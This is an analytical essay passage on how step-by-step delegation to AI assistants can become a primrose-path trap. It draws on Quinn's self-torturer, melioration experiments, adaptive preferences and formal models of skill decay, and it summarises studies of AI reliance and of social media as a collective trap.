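Weisdorf holds that early farmers produced more food per person than foragers, whereas Bowles measured food per hour. Both could be right about productivity, since people who work longer can produce more in total but less per hour. They differ more over why people continued. Weisdorf thinks the extra food drew people into farming, while Bowles gives more weight to population growth and military strength.

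On either account, the people who took the early steps mostly didn't suffer the harm that followed. Domesticating rice in China may have taken as long as 5,000 years, or about 200 generations, so nobody lived through both the beginning and the end. A family that planted its first plot probably ate better that year, while its distant descendants lived in crowded villages and worked longer days. For the family, that harm was an externality because it fell on other people. Farming could therefore have trapped a whole population without being a primrose-path trap for anyone in it, since each generation may have done the best it could in the situation it inherited.

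It is also hard to say that farming made those descendants worse off, since most of them wouldn't have been born without the extra food. People alive today have even less reason to complain, because the cities and medicine they rely on would be impossible without farming. The person in the email story is in a simpler position, because they lived through all five steps and can remember what life was like in the second month.

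### A person who can see every step coming

The first farmers couldn't foresee their descendants' lives, and no traveler in Ithaca could save the trains alone. The philosopher Warren Quinn described a person who has full information and complete control, yet seems to have good reason to keep going until the outcome is terrible. The case first appeared in 1990 and is the subject of *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1994).

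A man agrees to wear a device that passes electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0, which is off, to 1,000. Once a week, he may try all the settings, after which the dial goes back to where it was. He then leaves it there or moves it up by one, which earns him $10,000. Except during these weekly trials, he can never turn it down.

He can't feel any difference between one setting and the next, so each week he appears to have a good reason to take the money. But he can easily feel the difference between settings that are far apart, and the highest ones are agonizing. If he takes every offer, after about nineteen years he will have $10 million and will want to give it all back to return to 0.

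The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes his preferences as a loop. He prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, but he also prefers 0 to 1,000. Someone with such preferences can lose money by accepting trades that each look good. Suppose a man prefers computer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and would pay a dollar for each improvement. If he starts with C, he will pay to trade it for B, then B for A, and then A for C. He ends up with the computer he started with and three dollars less.

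Everyone in the debate agrees that the self-torturer should take some of the money and stop before the pain becomes terrible, but they disagree about whether any single turn of the dial is a mistake.

Standard decision theory implies that at least one of the thousand changes leaves the man worse off. If each setting has a score for how well off he is there, counting both money and pain, then the score at 1,000 minus the score at 0 equals the sum of the changes in between. He is worse off at 1,000 than at 0, so that sum is negative, and at least one of the changes must be negative too. Budolfson (2024), in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, defends this view by comparing the pain to pollution. A factory's first units of pollution may be worth what they allow it to produce, but at some point another unit does more harm than good. Similarly, another $10,000 matters less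 to the man as he gets richer, and eventually it no longer makes up for the added pain.

The philosophers Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy argued that a step he can't feel could still hurt him. He could test each setting many times and write down how it felt. He might call one setting "slightly painful" 96.3% of the time and the next one 96% of the time. He wouldn't notice this difference in a single comparison, but his notes would give him reason to expect more pain at the higher setting.

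Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, reject the conclusion that some particular turn of the dial must be a mistake. They imagine researchers offering a man with chronic back pain $100,000 to take a single injection that will make his pain imperceptibly worse. It seems reasonable for him to accept, however much pain he is already in. But if a certain turn is a mistake for the self-torturer, a man already in that much pain should refuse the same bargain even as a one-time offer.

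They also describe a smoker for whom each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. If one cigarette is worth the risk, so is the next, and standard theory seems to allow only always smoking or never smoking. Yet someone who smokes a few cigarettes and then quits doesn't seem irrational.

Tenenbaum and Raffman conclude that a pattern of choices can be irrational even when no choice within it is. They compare avoiding pain to writing a book. An author can read one more newspaper article and still finish the book, but not if they do so every time. The author can choose which hours to write, as long as there are enough of them. The self-torturer likewise has many acceptable places to stop, but has to stop at one of them.

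Luke Elson replied that this may be only a version of an ancient puzzle about heaps. Removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, yet someone who keeps removing grains will end up without one. Elson argues in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* that if vague projects merely produce this puzzle, they give no reason to revise decision theory. The argument from adding up changes is also very hard to resist if a single score can measure how well off the man is at each setting, so its critics do better to question whether any such score exists for a choice between agony and money.

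This matters for delegation because people usually judge requests to an assistant one at a time. If Tenenbaum and Raffman are right, the person in the email story could examine each of the five requests and find nothing wrong with any, even if making all five was a mistake. If the standard view is right, at least one step in such a series is a mistake, but the person may be unable to tell which. Budolfson stresses that nobody can know in advance what it is like to live with that much pain and money, and that the self-torturer may recognize the best place to stop only after passing it.

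Quinn advised deciding on a reasonable stopping point at the start and keeping to it. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, objects that this can't explain what goes wrong when someone never makes a plan. A man who vaguely intends to stop before the pain gets too bad, and then continues to 1,000, hasn't broken any plan but has still acted irrationally. White proposes to judge him by the plans it would have been reasonable to make at the start, whether or not he made one. The same standard could apply to delegation that builds up without anyone choosing the total, because the person in the email story could have planned how much to delegate but didn't.

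### How the self-torturer differs from someone who meliorates

In the keys experiment, each press of the tempting key lengthened later waits, so earlier choices changed the value of later ones. Tenenbaum and Raffman note that in Quinn's puzzle, the value of each dial setting to the man doesn't depend on his earlier choices. His problem is that each step adds too little pain to notice. They think the puzzle remains even if he can barely feel each increase, as long as it is slight compared with the money.

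The two problems also need different remedies. The people at the keys didn't know about the penalty and needed to take it into account in each choice. The self-torturer already knows everything relevant and can try the worst setting every week. He needs a limit on how far to go in total, because more information about the next step won't help him.

Delegation can combine both problems. When the person leaves one email to the assistant, they lose too little practice to notice, as with one turn of the dial. If the lost practice also makes the next email slightly harder to write, it changes the value of later choices, as in the keys experiment. The five big steps in the story fit Quinn's case less well, because anyone would notice handing over their calendar and could, at least at first, take it back.

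## What makes an outcome regrettable, and for whom

The person in the email story could have come to rely too much on AI without making an obvious mistake at any step. Whether they did depends on what counts as too much, and how they feel about it now is only part of the answer.

### Feeling regret and having reason for it

Suppose an AI assistant has spent months ranking messages from a user's old friend near the bottom, and the friend has given up writing to them. The user doesn't know this and is delighted with the assistant. They have reason for regret but don't feel any. Someone else might read an alarming article about AI and regret a year of delegation that only benefited them.

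Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, also distinguishes regret that amounts to wishing, all things considered, that one had acted differently from the milder regret of recognizing that a choice had a bad side. A person who misses balancing their own accounts but would hand them over again has only the milder kind. People who specialize successfully can feel this milder regret too.

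Someone can end up worse off than they might have been without having good reason to wish they had chosen differently. One of Harman's examples is a woman who had a child at fourteen. She may accept that her life would have gone much better if she had waited, but she doesn't wish she had, because she loves the child she has. Harman considers this perfectly reasonable.

Comparing outcomes is the most sensible way to judge whether delegation is regrettable, because people's feelings depend on what they happen to notice, and what they can reasonably wish for depends on attachments they form along the way. So a level of delegation is regrettable for someone if it leaves them clearly worse off than another level they could have kept. This doesn't mean they were foolish, since they may have had no way of knowing.

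### The starting point and the best stopping point

Full delegation to AI can be compared with no delegation, or with the best level of delegation that was available along the way. People who defend heavy use of AI often make the first comparison when they ask whether anyone would really go back to doing everything by hand.

Full delegation can beat the starting point and lose to the best stopping point. Suppose we could put a monthly dollar value on each arrangement in the email story, counting the hours saved as well as missed messages, lost skills and everything else:

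| Arrangement | Monthly value compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| No AI | $0 |
| The assistant drafts replies | $60 |
| It also sends routine replies | $100 |
| It also ranks messages | $90 |
| It also keeps the calendar | $75 |
| It also runs the budget | $50 |

The person ends up $50 a month better off than when they started, so they can truthfully say they wouldn't go back. But they are $50 a month worse off than in the second month. They took the later steps because they saw the benefits and missed some of the costs. For example, letting the assistant rank messages might have saved time worth $20 a month and caused losses worth $30 that the person didn't count.

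The person gained overall, but this is still a primrose-path trap because they could have kept the arrangement worth $100. The self-torturer does even worse if he never stops, because he ends up worse off than when he started.

Hardly anyone stops at exactly the best point, so a small shortfall shouldn't count as a trap. If the person had stopped at $95 instead of $100, it wouldn't be worth worrying about. The shortfall has to be large enough to matter, and how large that is will always be a matter of judgment. Beneficial specialization should then mean an outcome that is better than the starting point and not far short of the best stopping point. Otherwise the arrangement worth $50 would count as both a trap and a success.

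The person must also have been able to keep the better arrangement. If their employer required everyone to use the assistant's ranking, they couldn't have kept the arrangement they had in the second month. They might still have a complaint against the employer, but they didn't give up a better arrangement that they could have kept.

### Offering the whole package at once

In practice, nobody can fill in such a table. A rougher method is to ask whether the person would have accepted the end state if someone had fully described and offered it to them at the start. This whole-package test replaces one person's many small decisions with a single large one, as Kahn's imagined vote did for the people of Ithaca.

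The test gives the right result in clear cases. Nobody would accept a lifetime of agony for $10 million, so the self-torturer's end state fails. Most people would accept a life of buying food from shops, even if they were told frankly how helpless they would be without farmers, so that outcome passes for them.

But the answer depends on which options people can choose from. If the only options were full delegation and no AI, the person in the table would choose full delegation and gain $50. If all six arrangements were available, they would choose the one worth $100. The test therefore has to include the arrangements between no AI and full delegation, or it will miss every trap that leaves people better off than when they started.

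People may also be unable to understand a full description in advance. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines someone with a single chance to become a vampire. All their friends have become vampires and love it, but say that no human can understand what it is like. Paul argues that people can't make such a choice in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and comparing how much they would value it. Paul's main real-life example is having a first child.

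It is much easier to find out beforehand what letting software pay the bills is like. Wealthy people have long had secretaries, accountants and housekeepers, and anyone can ask them. Paul's problem is more serious for someone considering letting an AI guide nearly all their decisions for decades, because nobody has lived that way yet. A month's trial would help them learn how it feels, but not how ten years of it would change them.

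The other difficulty is that people's preferences change. Someone who refuses the package at the start may be glad of it by the end, and it isn't obvious which opinion should count.

### The contented delegator

Suppose the person in the email story once took pride in running their own affairs and would have refused the final arrangement. A year later they are happy with it, find budgets tedious, and can't see why they ever cared. If being content with an outcome were enough to make it not regrettable, nobody in this position could be in a trap.

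The philosopher Jon Elster gave a well-known reason to doubt that people's contentment with an outcome settles whether it is regrettable. In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they must be sour. Elster called this adaptive preference formation, in which people adjust what they want to what they can get. The fox dislikes the grapes only because it can't have them, so its dislike is a poor reason for keeping them away. If we judged the fox's situation only by how well it satisfied the fox's wants, we would miss this and conclude that keeping the grapes out of reach did no harm.

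At first, the person can go back to handling their own email whenever they like, unlike the fox, who could not reach the grapes. As their skills fade, their situation becomes more like the fox's. If drawing up a budget now feels hopeless, it is comforting to believe that budgets were never worth the trouble.

However, people also change their minds because they have learned something, which Elster distinguished from sour grapes. One way to tell the two apart is to restore the lost option. If the person got their old skill back and still preferred to leave the budget to the assistant, they had probably learned that they dislike budgeting. If they soon wanted to do it themselves again, their earlier contentment was closer to sour grapes.

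Adjusting one's wishes to what is possible can also be sensible. Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* argues that many preferences other philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. Someone who can no longer run because of bad knees may come to love swimming, and that pleasure still seems to count.

Harman's paper offers a more precise way to examine contentment. People often choose to do something because they expect to be glad they did it. Harman, deciding whether to work on a paper or see a movie, expected to be glad to have worked and took this as a reason to work. This is good reasoning because working was the better choice, and that is why Harman would be glad. The fourteen-year-old could use the same argument to justify having a child now, since she too would be glad. But she would be glad because she loved the child, which isn't a reason she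 has before the child exists.

Being glad of a choice later is therefore evidence for it, but other facts can cancel that evidence. Harman lists several, including having misleading information and being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. Harman also considers someone who likes challenging authority and is thinking of joining the Army Reserves. They know the army would make them more respectful and that they would come to value the change. Harman argues that expecting to value it isn't a good reason to join.

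The contented delegator's gladness supports the arrangement if they are glad because their bills are paid on time and their evenings are free, but not if they are glad only because they don't know about the friend who stopped writing, or because they have become someone who can't imagine being in charge. The neighbor who stopped after two steps may be just as content, and if their circumstances are the same, they can't both have found the best place to stop.

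Asking which neighbor is more content wouldn't help either, because someone can be happier with an unwise choice than she would have been with the wise one. Harman describes a mother of four who can barely cope and knows that a fifth child would make the whole family worse off. Not having the child is the wiser choice, but she would be only mildly glad of it, whereas she would be intensely glad of having the child if she went ahead.

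### Weighing earlier and later selves

When someone's values change, we could judge their choices by the earlier values, the later ones, or a compromise between them. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argued for a compromise in a 2019 book, summarized in Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021). Pettigrew treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves, with the present self deciding for them all. The present self may favor its own values somewhat, but it must give some weight to the future selves who will live with the result. It may also owe something to past selves who made sacrifices for it, such as one who spent years learning to write well.

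The calculation is a weighted average. Suppose the person's present self, who still likes being in charge, rates full delegation at 3 out of 10 and stopping after the second step at 7. Their future self, who has got used to the assistant, would rate full delegation at 8 and the earlier stop at 5. If the present self gets a share *w* of the weight and the future self gets the rest, the two options score:

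- full delegation: 3*w* + 8(1 − *w*) = 8 − 5*w*
- stopping after the second step: 7*w* + 5(1 − *w*) = 5 + 2*w*

Stopping scores higher if *w* is more than 3/7, or about 43%, so with equal weights the person should stop. They should carry on if they give their future self more than 4/7 of the weight.

The answer therefore depends on the weights, and the theory offers little guidance on how to choose them. Burri (2022), in a *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, raises this objection with one of Pettigrew's own cases. Fernando can make an irreversible commitment to give a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to do so now, but knows that once he retires he'll want to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks he should sign up, partly because people may give more weight to selves whose values are close to their present ones. Burri then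 imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now but will prefer the charity later. By the same reasoning, she should choose the portraits, although it seems at least as reasonable for her to follow her future self's better values.

A formula for combining values can't determine which of them are worth having. If the person once valued independence and now values ease, it matters whether independence was worth caring about, and people reasonably disagree about that. But using the formula does rule out judging the outcome only by the values the person holds after adapting.

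### Which choices economists respect

Economists usually avoid judging people's values by assuming that whatever someone chooses is better for them. This doesn't work when a person makes opposite choices in different situations. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim (2008) describes a solution he developed with the economist Antonio Rangel. It still relies on people's choices rather than on estimates of what would make them happiest. Roughly, one option counts as better than another if the person never picks the second when the first is available. When their choices conflict, the method doesn't rank the two options unless there is good reason to ignore some of the choices.

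A good reason not to treat a choice as showing what a person wanted would be evidence that they misunderstood what they were choosing. In one of Bernheim and Rangel's examples, American visitors to Britain step into the road after looking only to the left, because they are used to traffic coming from that side. Their stepping out doesn't show that they wanted to be hit by a car.

Suppose the person in the email story would refuse the whole package but accepts the third step, which leads to it. If they accepted because they didn't realize their skills would fade, we can ignore that choice and respect the refusal. But if they understood everything, as the self-torturer does, there is no misunderstanding to correct, so the method can't rank the two outcomes or help someone decide whether to stop.

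Bernheim also explains why choices can't reveal everything about a person's well-being. A man might share a prize fairly to avoid feeling guilty, yet be happier if someone else gave him all of it. His choices would never reveal this, because he'd feel just as guilty if he chose to let someone else be unfair on his behalf. Similarly, some people might be much happier without responsibility for their own finances but too ashamed to give it up. Their refusal to delegate would then be misleading evidence about their well-being.

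### What Claude users regretted

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of harmful reliance in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week of December 2025. AI models, rather than company staff, read the conversations and rated them for three kinds of risk: that a user would come to believe something false, adopt value judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their own values.

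Severe cases were rare, occurring in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions, according to Anthropic's summary. Conversations about relationships and lifestyle were the riskiest, with about 8% showing at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with under 1% for software development. In typical risky cases, users kept asking what to say to a partner or relative and sent Claude's wording unchanged. Most of them asked for this help and rarely questioned it, so Claude wasn't pushing them to do this.

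These rates measure the risk of harm. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had happened, such as a user returning to say they wished they had trusted their own intuition. They found signs that users had acted against their values in 0.018% of conversations, and that users had adopted and acted on false beliefs in 0.048%.

The researchers examined more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got more thumbs up than average. Ratings were below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values or adopted someone else's judgments. But users who had apparently acted on false beliefs still gave above-average ratings.

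The study compared different conversations and didn't follow the same users over time, so it doesn't show that people like such help until they act on it and then regret it. Regret was also one of the signs that the models used to identify harm, so the low ratings of conversations where users regretted acting are unsurprising. The high ratings from people with false beliefs are more informative, because they show that users may be satisfied for a bad reason.

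The study provides little evidence of how often people regret delegating too much overall. It examined each conversation separately, so it couldn't detect a habit that had built up over a year, and it may have missed people who regretted relying on Claude and stopped using it. It also didn't count lost skill as harm unless the person needed that skill to understand the world or act on their values. For example, it considers it harmless for someone who has GPS to lose the ability to navigate by the stars. Someone who forgot how to budget and was happy about it probably wouldn't be counted in these figures, and perhaps shouldn't be.

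### Users who wish a product didn't exist

Someone may also regret a situation that other people's choices created and that they couldn't have avoided by choosing differently. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) reports an example among US college students who used TikTok or Instagram.

The researchers first found the smallest payment each student would accept to deactivate their own account for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. They then told students about a possible larger study in which all participating students at their university would deactivate together. Each student said whether they preferred this to no change, and how much they would pay for it or need to be paid to accept it. The students had reason to answer honestly because the researchers said they would carry out the choices of some students picked at random.

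On average, TikTok users wanted to be paid $55 to leave the platform while others stayed, but would have paid $24 for everyone, including themselves, to leave. Instagram users wanted $47 to leave alone and would have paid $6 for everyone to leave. 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users preferred everyone to leave. The most common reason they gave for still using the platforms was fear of missing out.

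These answers are consistent because they use different starting points. If a campus without TikTok is worth $0 to a student, then on average using TikTok along with everyone else is worth −$24, and being the only one to leave is worth $55 less, or −$79. Each student is therefore right to stay, although on average they would be better off if nobody used it. The harm is an externality that users impose on one another and on non-users, who would have paid an average of $65 to get others off TikTok. It isn't a primrose-path trap, because no student has gone past a good stopping point of their own.

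The results probably exaggerate how many students feel this way. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users who began the surveys agreed to take part, and those who refused may like the platforms more. Among Instagram users who refused, 39% preferred a world without it, compared with 57% of those who agreed. The larger deactivation never took place, and students asked about the Instagram version thought it had only a 45% chance of happening. TikTok users also disagreed a lot, which the average doesn't show. When the researchers simply asked them whether they would prefer a world without TikTok, only 33% said yes.

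The researchers ran the same experiment with map apps. On average, users preferred keeping the apps to having everyone lose them, so the method doesn't make every popular product look like a trap.

An email assistant might resemble either product. If it only saves its owner time, it is like a map app, and the owner can judge it by what it does for them. But if colleagues start to expect an instant, polished reply to every message, someone who still writes their own will look slow, and may adopt an assistant they wish nobody had. They could not then return to their starting point by giving it up, because their colleagues would no longer be writing their own emails.

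## Costs to one's later self that each step leaves out

Internalities, the costs that a person's choices impose on them later, can trap that person even when nobody else is involved. By contrast, someone who adopts an AI assistant because all their colleagues have one is dealing with costs that other people created.

### Putting the hidden cost into a formula

Herrnstein and colleagues explain internalities with a person who eats only hamburger and caviar and gets both free. Hamburger tastes the same however often they eat it, but caviar loses its appeal if they have had a lot of it lately. Someone who takes this into account rations the caviar so that it is always a treat. A meliorating person picks whatever would taste better today, and so keeps eating caviar until it is no better than hamburger, which leaves them no better off than if they had only hamburger.

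We can describe delegation in the same way. Let *x* be the share of tasks a person delegates, from 0 to 1. Let *a*(*x*) be the value they get from each task they delegate, and *b*(*x*) the value they get from each task they do themselves. Both depend on *x*, because people who delegate more get less practice. The total value is then

*U*(*x*) = *x*·*a*(*x*) + (1 − *x*)·*b*(*x*)

A meliorating person delegates more whenever *a*(*x*) is larger than *b*(*x*). A maximizing person looks at the slope of *U*, which is how much the total changes when *x* rises slightly:

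*U*′(*x*) = [*a*(*x*) − *b*(*x*)] + [*x*·*a*′(*x*) + (1 − *x*)·*b*′(*x*)]

The difference *a*(*x*) − *b*(*x*) is the visible gain from handing one more task to the assistant. The rest of the formula, the internality, adds up how a further loss of practice changes the value of all the person's tasks, including those they have already delegated. The internality is negative if delegation erodes a useful skill.

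Herrnstein and colleagues multiply the internality by a weight, μ, that represents how much of it the person takes into account, from 0 (pure melioration) to 1 (maximizing).

### One fading skill and three assistants

Suppose a task that someone does themselves is worth 5 when they are in full practice, and that this falls to 3 as they approach full delegation, so *b*(*x*) = 5 − 2*x*. A delegated task is worth 10 at first. It becomes less valuable as the person's skill fades, perhaps because they give vaguer instructions or miss more mistakes. How quickly it does so depends on the assistant:

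| How much the assistant's help depends on the user's skill | *a*(*x*) | Value with no delegation | Value at the best stopping point | Value at full delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily | 10 − 7*x* | 5 | 5.45, at *x* = 0.3 | 3 |
| Moderately | 10 − 4*x* | 5 | 6.125, at *x* = 0.75 | 6 |
| Slightly | 10 − 2*x* | 5 | 8, at *x* = 1 | 8 |

A meliorating person eventually delegates everything to any of these assistants, because a delegated task always looks more valuable than one they do themselves. If the help depends heavily on their skill, this is a trap, and they start with 5 and end with 3. When they have delegated 90% of their tasks, a delegated task is worth 3.7 and one of their own is worth 3.2, so handing over the rest still seems sensible, even though both values are well below 5. At full delegation both are worth 3, and the assistant no longer has any advantage, as happened with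 the caviar.

If the help depends moderately on their skill, they end with 6. That is better than where they started and only 2% less than they would have had by stopping at the best point, which is too small a loss to call a trap. If the help depends slightly on their skill, they end with 8 and could not have done better by stopping earlier.

The person's own skill fades by the same amount in each case, but the cases differ in how much the AI's worth to them depends on that skill. If we write *a*(*x*) as 10 − *kx*, full delegation is best when *k* is 3.5 or less. When *k* is between 3.5 and 5, the person delegates too much but still gains overall, and when it is above 5, they end up worse off than when they started.

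An internality therefore doesn't create a trap by itself. With the assistant that depends only slightly on skill, moving further toward delegation always brings a hidden loss of 2 per unit of *x*, but a visible gain of 5. The early steps don't distinguish the cases either, because the slope of *U* at *x* = 0 is 3 with every assistant. Even someone who counted every loss would start delegating.

If the help didn't depend on the user's skill, so that a delegated task was always worth 10, the internality would shrink to zero as the user approached full delegation, because the fading skill would affect only the few tasks they still did themselves. For example, someone who always has a calculator loses very little by being slow at long division.

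### Why a warning may not be enough

Nobody told the subjects in the keys experiment about the penalty. Herrnstein and colleagues later tested 36 people on much the same task, with two money dispensers instead of keys, and gave some of them hints about the penalty for choosing the faster one.

Toward the end of the session, people who got no hint chose the faster dispenser 86% of the time. Others, who read that their choices might change the speed of both dispensers, chose it 73% of the time. A third group learned exactly which dispenser sped both up and which slowed both down. They still chose the faster one 40% of the time, and only three of the 12 came close to the best strategy. Asked why they had defied the instructions, some people said that they hadn't fully believed them, or that their own results seemed to contradict them. Their results could give that impression because that dispenser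 really was faster every time they compared the two.

The other experiments in the series suggest that fading skill would be especially easy to overlook, because it happens over months or years and people aren't shown how much skill they have left. People chose the tempting option about 85% of the time when the delay depended on their last ten choices, but a little under half the time when it depended on their last three. They also did much better when the penalty was a smaller coin whose value was shown on screen than when it was a longer wait.

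Outside a laboratory, however, people can learn from one another. Herrnstein and colleagues suggest that customs such as fixed working hours and three meals a day exist partly to stop people from doing whatever looks best at the moment. Someone who has watched a colleague forget how to do their job may not need to lose their own skills to learn that this can happen.

People may misjudge even the visible gain. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) reports a large behavioral study in which AI help always reduced effort but didn't always save time. Because the tasks felt easier, they also felt shorter than they were. Someone who delegates to save time could be wrong about both *a*(*x*) − *b*(*x*) and the internality, though the saved effort is a real benefit.

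### How skill and reliance affect each other

The formula for *U* compares levels of delegation but doesn't show how someone moves from one to another. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models this movement for a person who faces many similar tasks. It tracks the person's skill, *s*, and the share of tasks the person delegates, *p*. Both run from 0 to 1, and the AI has a fixed skill, *A*, on the same scale. Work done with skill *s* has a loss of (1 − *s*)², so a skill of 1 gives a loss of 0 and a skill of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.25.

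Two equations give the rates at which skill and delegation change:

- change in skill = *s*(1 − *s*) × [(1 − *p*)(1 − *s*) − Δ*ps*]
- change in delegation = κ*p*(1 − *p*) × [(1 − *s*)² − (1 − *A*)²]

In the equation for skill, (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*) is what the person learns from practice. They learn more when they do more of the tasks themselves and when they have more left to learn. The term Δ*ps* is what they forget, which grows with how much they delegate and how much skill they have, and Δ sets the strength of forgetting.

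In the equation for delegation, the person delegates more when the AI's work has a lower loss than their own and less when it has a higher one, and κ sets how quickly they adjust. This is melioration, because the person compares only current performance. The factors in front of the square brackets keep both quantities between 0 and 1.

The person eventually reaches one of two stable states, in which they either have full skill and delegate nothing or have no skill and delegate everything. Which one they reach depends on where they start.

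For example, suppose Δ is 2, the AI has a skill of 0.5, and a person is exactly as good as the AI. If they delegate 40% of their tasks, practice adds 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and forgetting subtracts 2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4. Their skill drops below the AI's, so they delegate more and practice even less. If they delegate only 25%, practice adds 0.375 and forgetting subtracts 0.25. They become better than the AI, start to delegate less, and continue to improve. The tipping point for this person is delegating one third of their tasks.

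Each level of skill has its own tipping point, which is how much a person can delegate to the AI before they will lose their skill. More skilled people can delegate at least as much as less skilled people before reaching that point, but anyone whose skill is less than perfect will lose it if they rely on the AI heavily enough.

The runaway loss happens only because people adjust their reliance to results. Someone who always delegated 40% of their tasks, whatever the results, would lose only part of their skill, which would settle at about 0.43. So Quinn's advice to the self-torturer, to choose a stopping point in advance and keep to it, would work here too.

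Better AI widens the range of starting points from which people lose their skill. Suppose the AI's skill rises from 0.5 to 0.8. A person with a skill of 0.8 now tips into losing it when they delegate 11% of their tasks, and less skilled people tip at that share or a lower one. Someone with a skill of 0.5 who delegates 25% of their tasks was safe with the weaker AI but will now end up with no skill. To prefer their own work, they now have to get past 0.8 instead of 0.5, and until they do, every comparison with the AI favors delegating more. Their skill rises at first, but so does the share they delegate, until they forget faster than they learn.

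Overestimating the AI has a similar effect, because people respond to how good they think it is. Huang and Vishnoi also consider people who learn something by studying the AI's work. Those people keep some skill even when they delegate everything, but the low-skill end state still exists.

All of this is a mathematical possibility. Huang and Vishnoi haven't fitted the model to data from real people, though they show how to do so with invented data. They also explain what would count against the model, such as finding that early reliance made no difference to later skill among people who started out equally skilled.

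### Whether the AI beats the best a person could become

Huang and Vishnoi also prove that anyone who starts out less skilled than the AI and delegates to it will, from some point on, do worse work than if they had never used it. People who keep their skill eventually close most of this gap, while those who lose it never do.

This result follows from the model's assumption that practice can bring every person to a perfect skill of 1, while the AI always stays below 1. Someone who works alone will therefore eventually overtake the AI. Even if the AI has a skill of 0.95, a person who delegates everything ends with a loss of 0.0025, compared with 0 for a person who never delegates.

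Suppose instead that practice can bring a person only to 0.8. Someone who works alone then ends with a loss of 0.04, 16 times the 0.0025 of someone who delegates everything. Since nobody catches up with the AI, everyone who starts delegating ends up delegating everything and loses their skill completely. They follow the same path as before, but it is now beneficial specialization because it leaves them with a smaller loss than working alone.

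Which assumption is more realistic depends on the task. No amount of practice will make a person as fast and accurate as a calculator. But a letter to an old friend succeeds when it says what the writer wanted to say, and an AI probably couldn't do that better than the writer at their best.

Even an AI above the human ceiling can leave people worse off if it sometimes fails. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models a firm whose AI outperforms its workers but can't always do the job alone, so their skill keeps some value as a backup. In the example above, a person with no skill has a loss of 1 whenever they have to work without the AI. If that happens more than about 4% of the time (roughly one day a month), they do worse on average than someone who never delegated and reached a skill of 0.8.

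*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) shows that unreliable AI can do harm even if nobody loses any skill. When an AI gets better at the tasks it can do but fails just as often, people may put in so much less effort that their average output falls.

The AI's output may also depend on the user's skill, as in the worked example with three assistants. Huang and Vishnoi model this by treating the effective skill of AI-assisted work as a weighted average of the user's skill and the AI's. If each counts for half, a person with no skill using an AI at 0.95 has an effective skill of 0.475. Their loss is about 0.28, seven times that of someone who practiced to 0.8 without AI. Yet assisted work beats unassisted work at every step, so the person still delegates everything. With these numbers, specialization becomes a trap once the user's skill counts for more than about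 16% of the result.

Huang and Vishnoi examine one remedy, which adds a penalty to every delegated task so that people take the loss of skill into account. A penalty of 0.21 makes an AI with a skill of 0.8 exactly as tempting as one with a skill of 0.5. That would keep the person who delegated 25% of their tasks from losing their skill. But the same penalty could do harm when practice can raise a person's skill only to 0.8 and the AI's skill is 0.95. A person near that ceiling would then give up the AI and accept a loss of 0.04 when they could have had 0.0025. People therefore need to know roughly how large the later loss from delegating is before they try to correct for it.

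### What a far-sighted worker would choose

The people in these examples ignore the future. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, instead suppose that whoever decides how much AI a worker uses knows that skill fades and plans accordingly. If *S* is the worker's skill and *u* is the share of the work they do with AI, their output is

(1 − *u*)*S* + (α + β*S* − γ*u*)*u*

The AI raises output in two ways. α is what it contributes regardless of who uses it, and β is how much more it contributes per unit of the user's skill. For drafting reports from a template, α is high and β is low, so a senior partner gets little more from the AI than a new employee does. For advising a client on strategy, the AI can't do much alone, but an experienced consultant who asks it the right questions can get a lot out of it. γ reflects that people delegate the easiest tasks first.

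A worker's skill moves toward their full potential multiplied by (1 − *u*), where *u* is the share of their work done with AI, so someone who uses AI for half their work ends up with half the skill they could have had. In the long run, the output formula has the same form as *U*(*x*), where a delegated task is worth α + β*S* − γ*u* and one's own work is worth *S*.

Caosun and Aral use α and β to divide uses of AI into five regions:

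| Region | What the decision-maker does | Worker's long-run position compared with no AI | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Doesn't adopt AI | The same | Plumbing, complex negotiations |
| II | Uses AI for part of the work | Worse | Entry-level financial analysis with AI drafting |
| III | Automates everything | Worse | Customer service scripts |
| IV | Uses AI for part of the work | Better | Experienced doctors with diagnostic AI |
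| V | Automates everything | Better | Data entry, correspondence from templates |

The examples are illustrations, not measurements. The region also depends on how people use the AI, so the same tool can leave a programmer better off if they review and revise its code, or worse off if they accept whatever it writes.

Full automation is better in the long run only if α − γ is larger than the worker's full potential, meaning the AI alone does better than the worker ever could. The change to Huang and Vishnoi's model led to the same condition.

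Caosun and Aral also find that a high β makes a good outcome more likely. This is compatible with the worked example, in which the assistant that depended most on skill was the worst one to end up with. An AI that rewards skill is valuable to people who keep theirs, but someone who delegates everything ends up with no skill, and β then contributes nothing. If two assistants are equally helpful on the first day, the one whose help comes mostly from β will be less helpful to that person later.

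### Ending lower than one started can still be worth it

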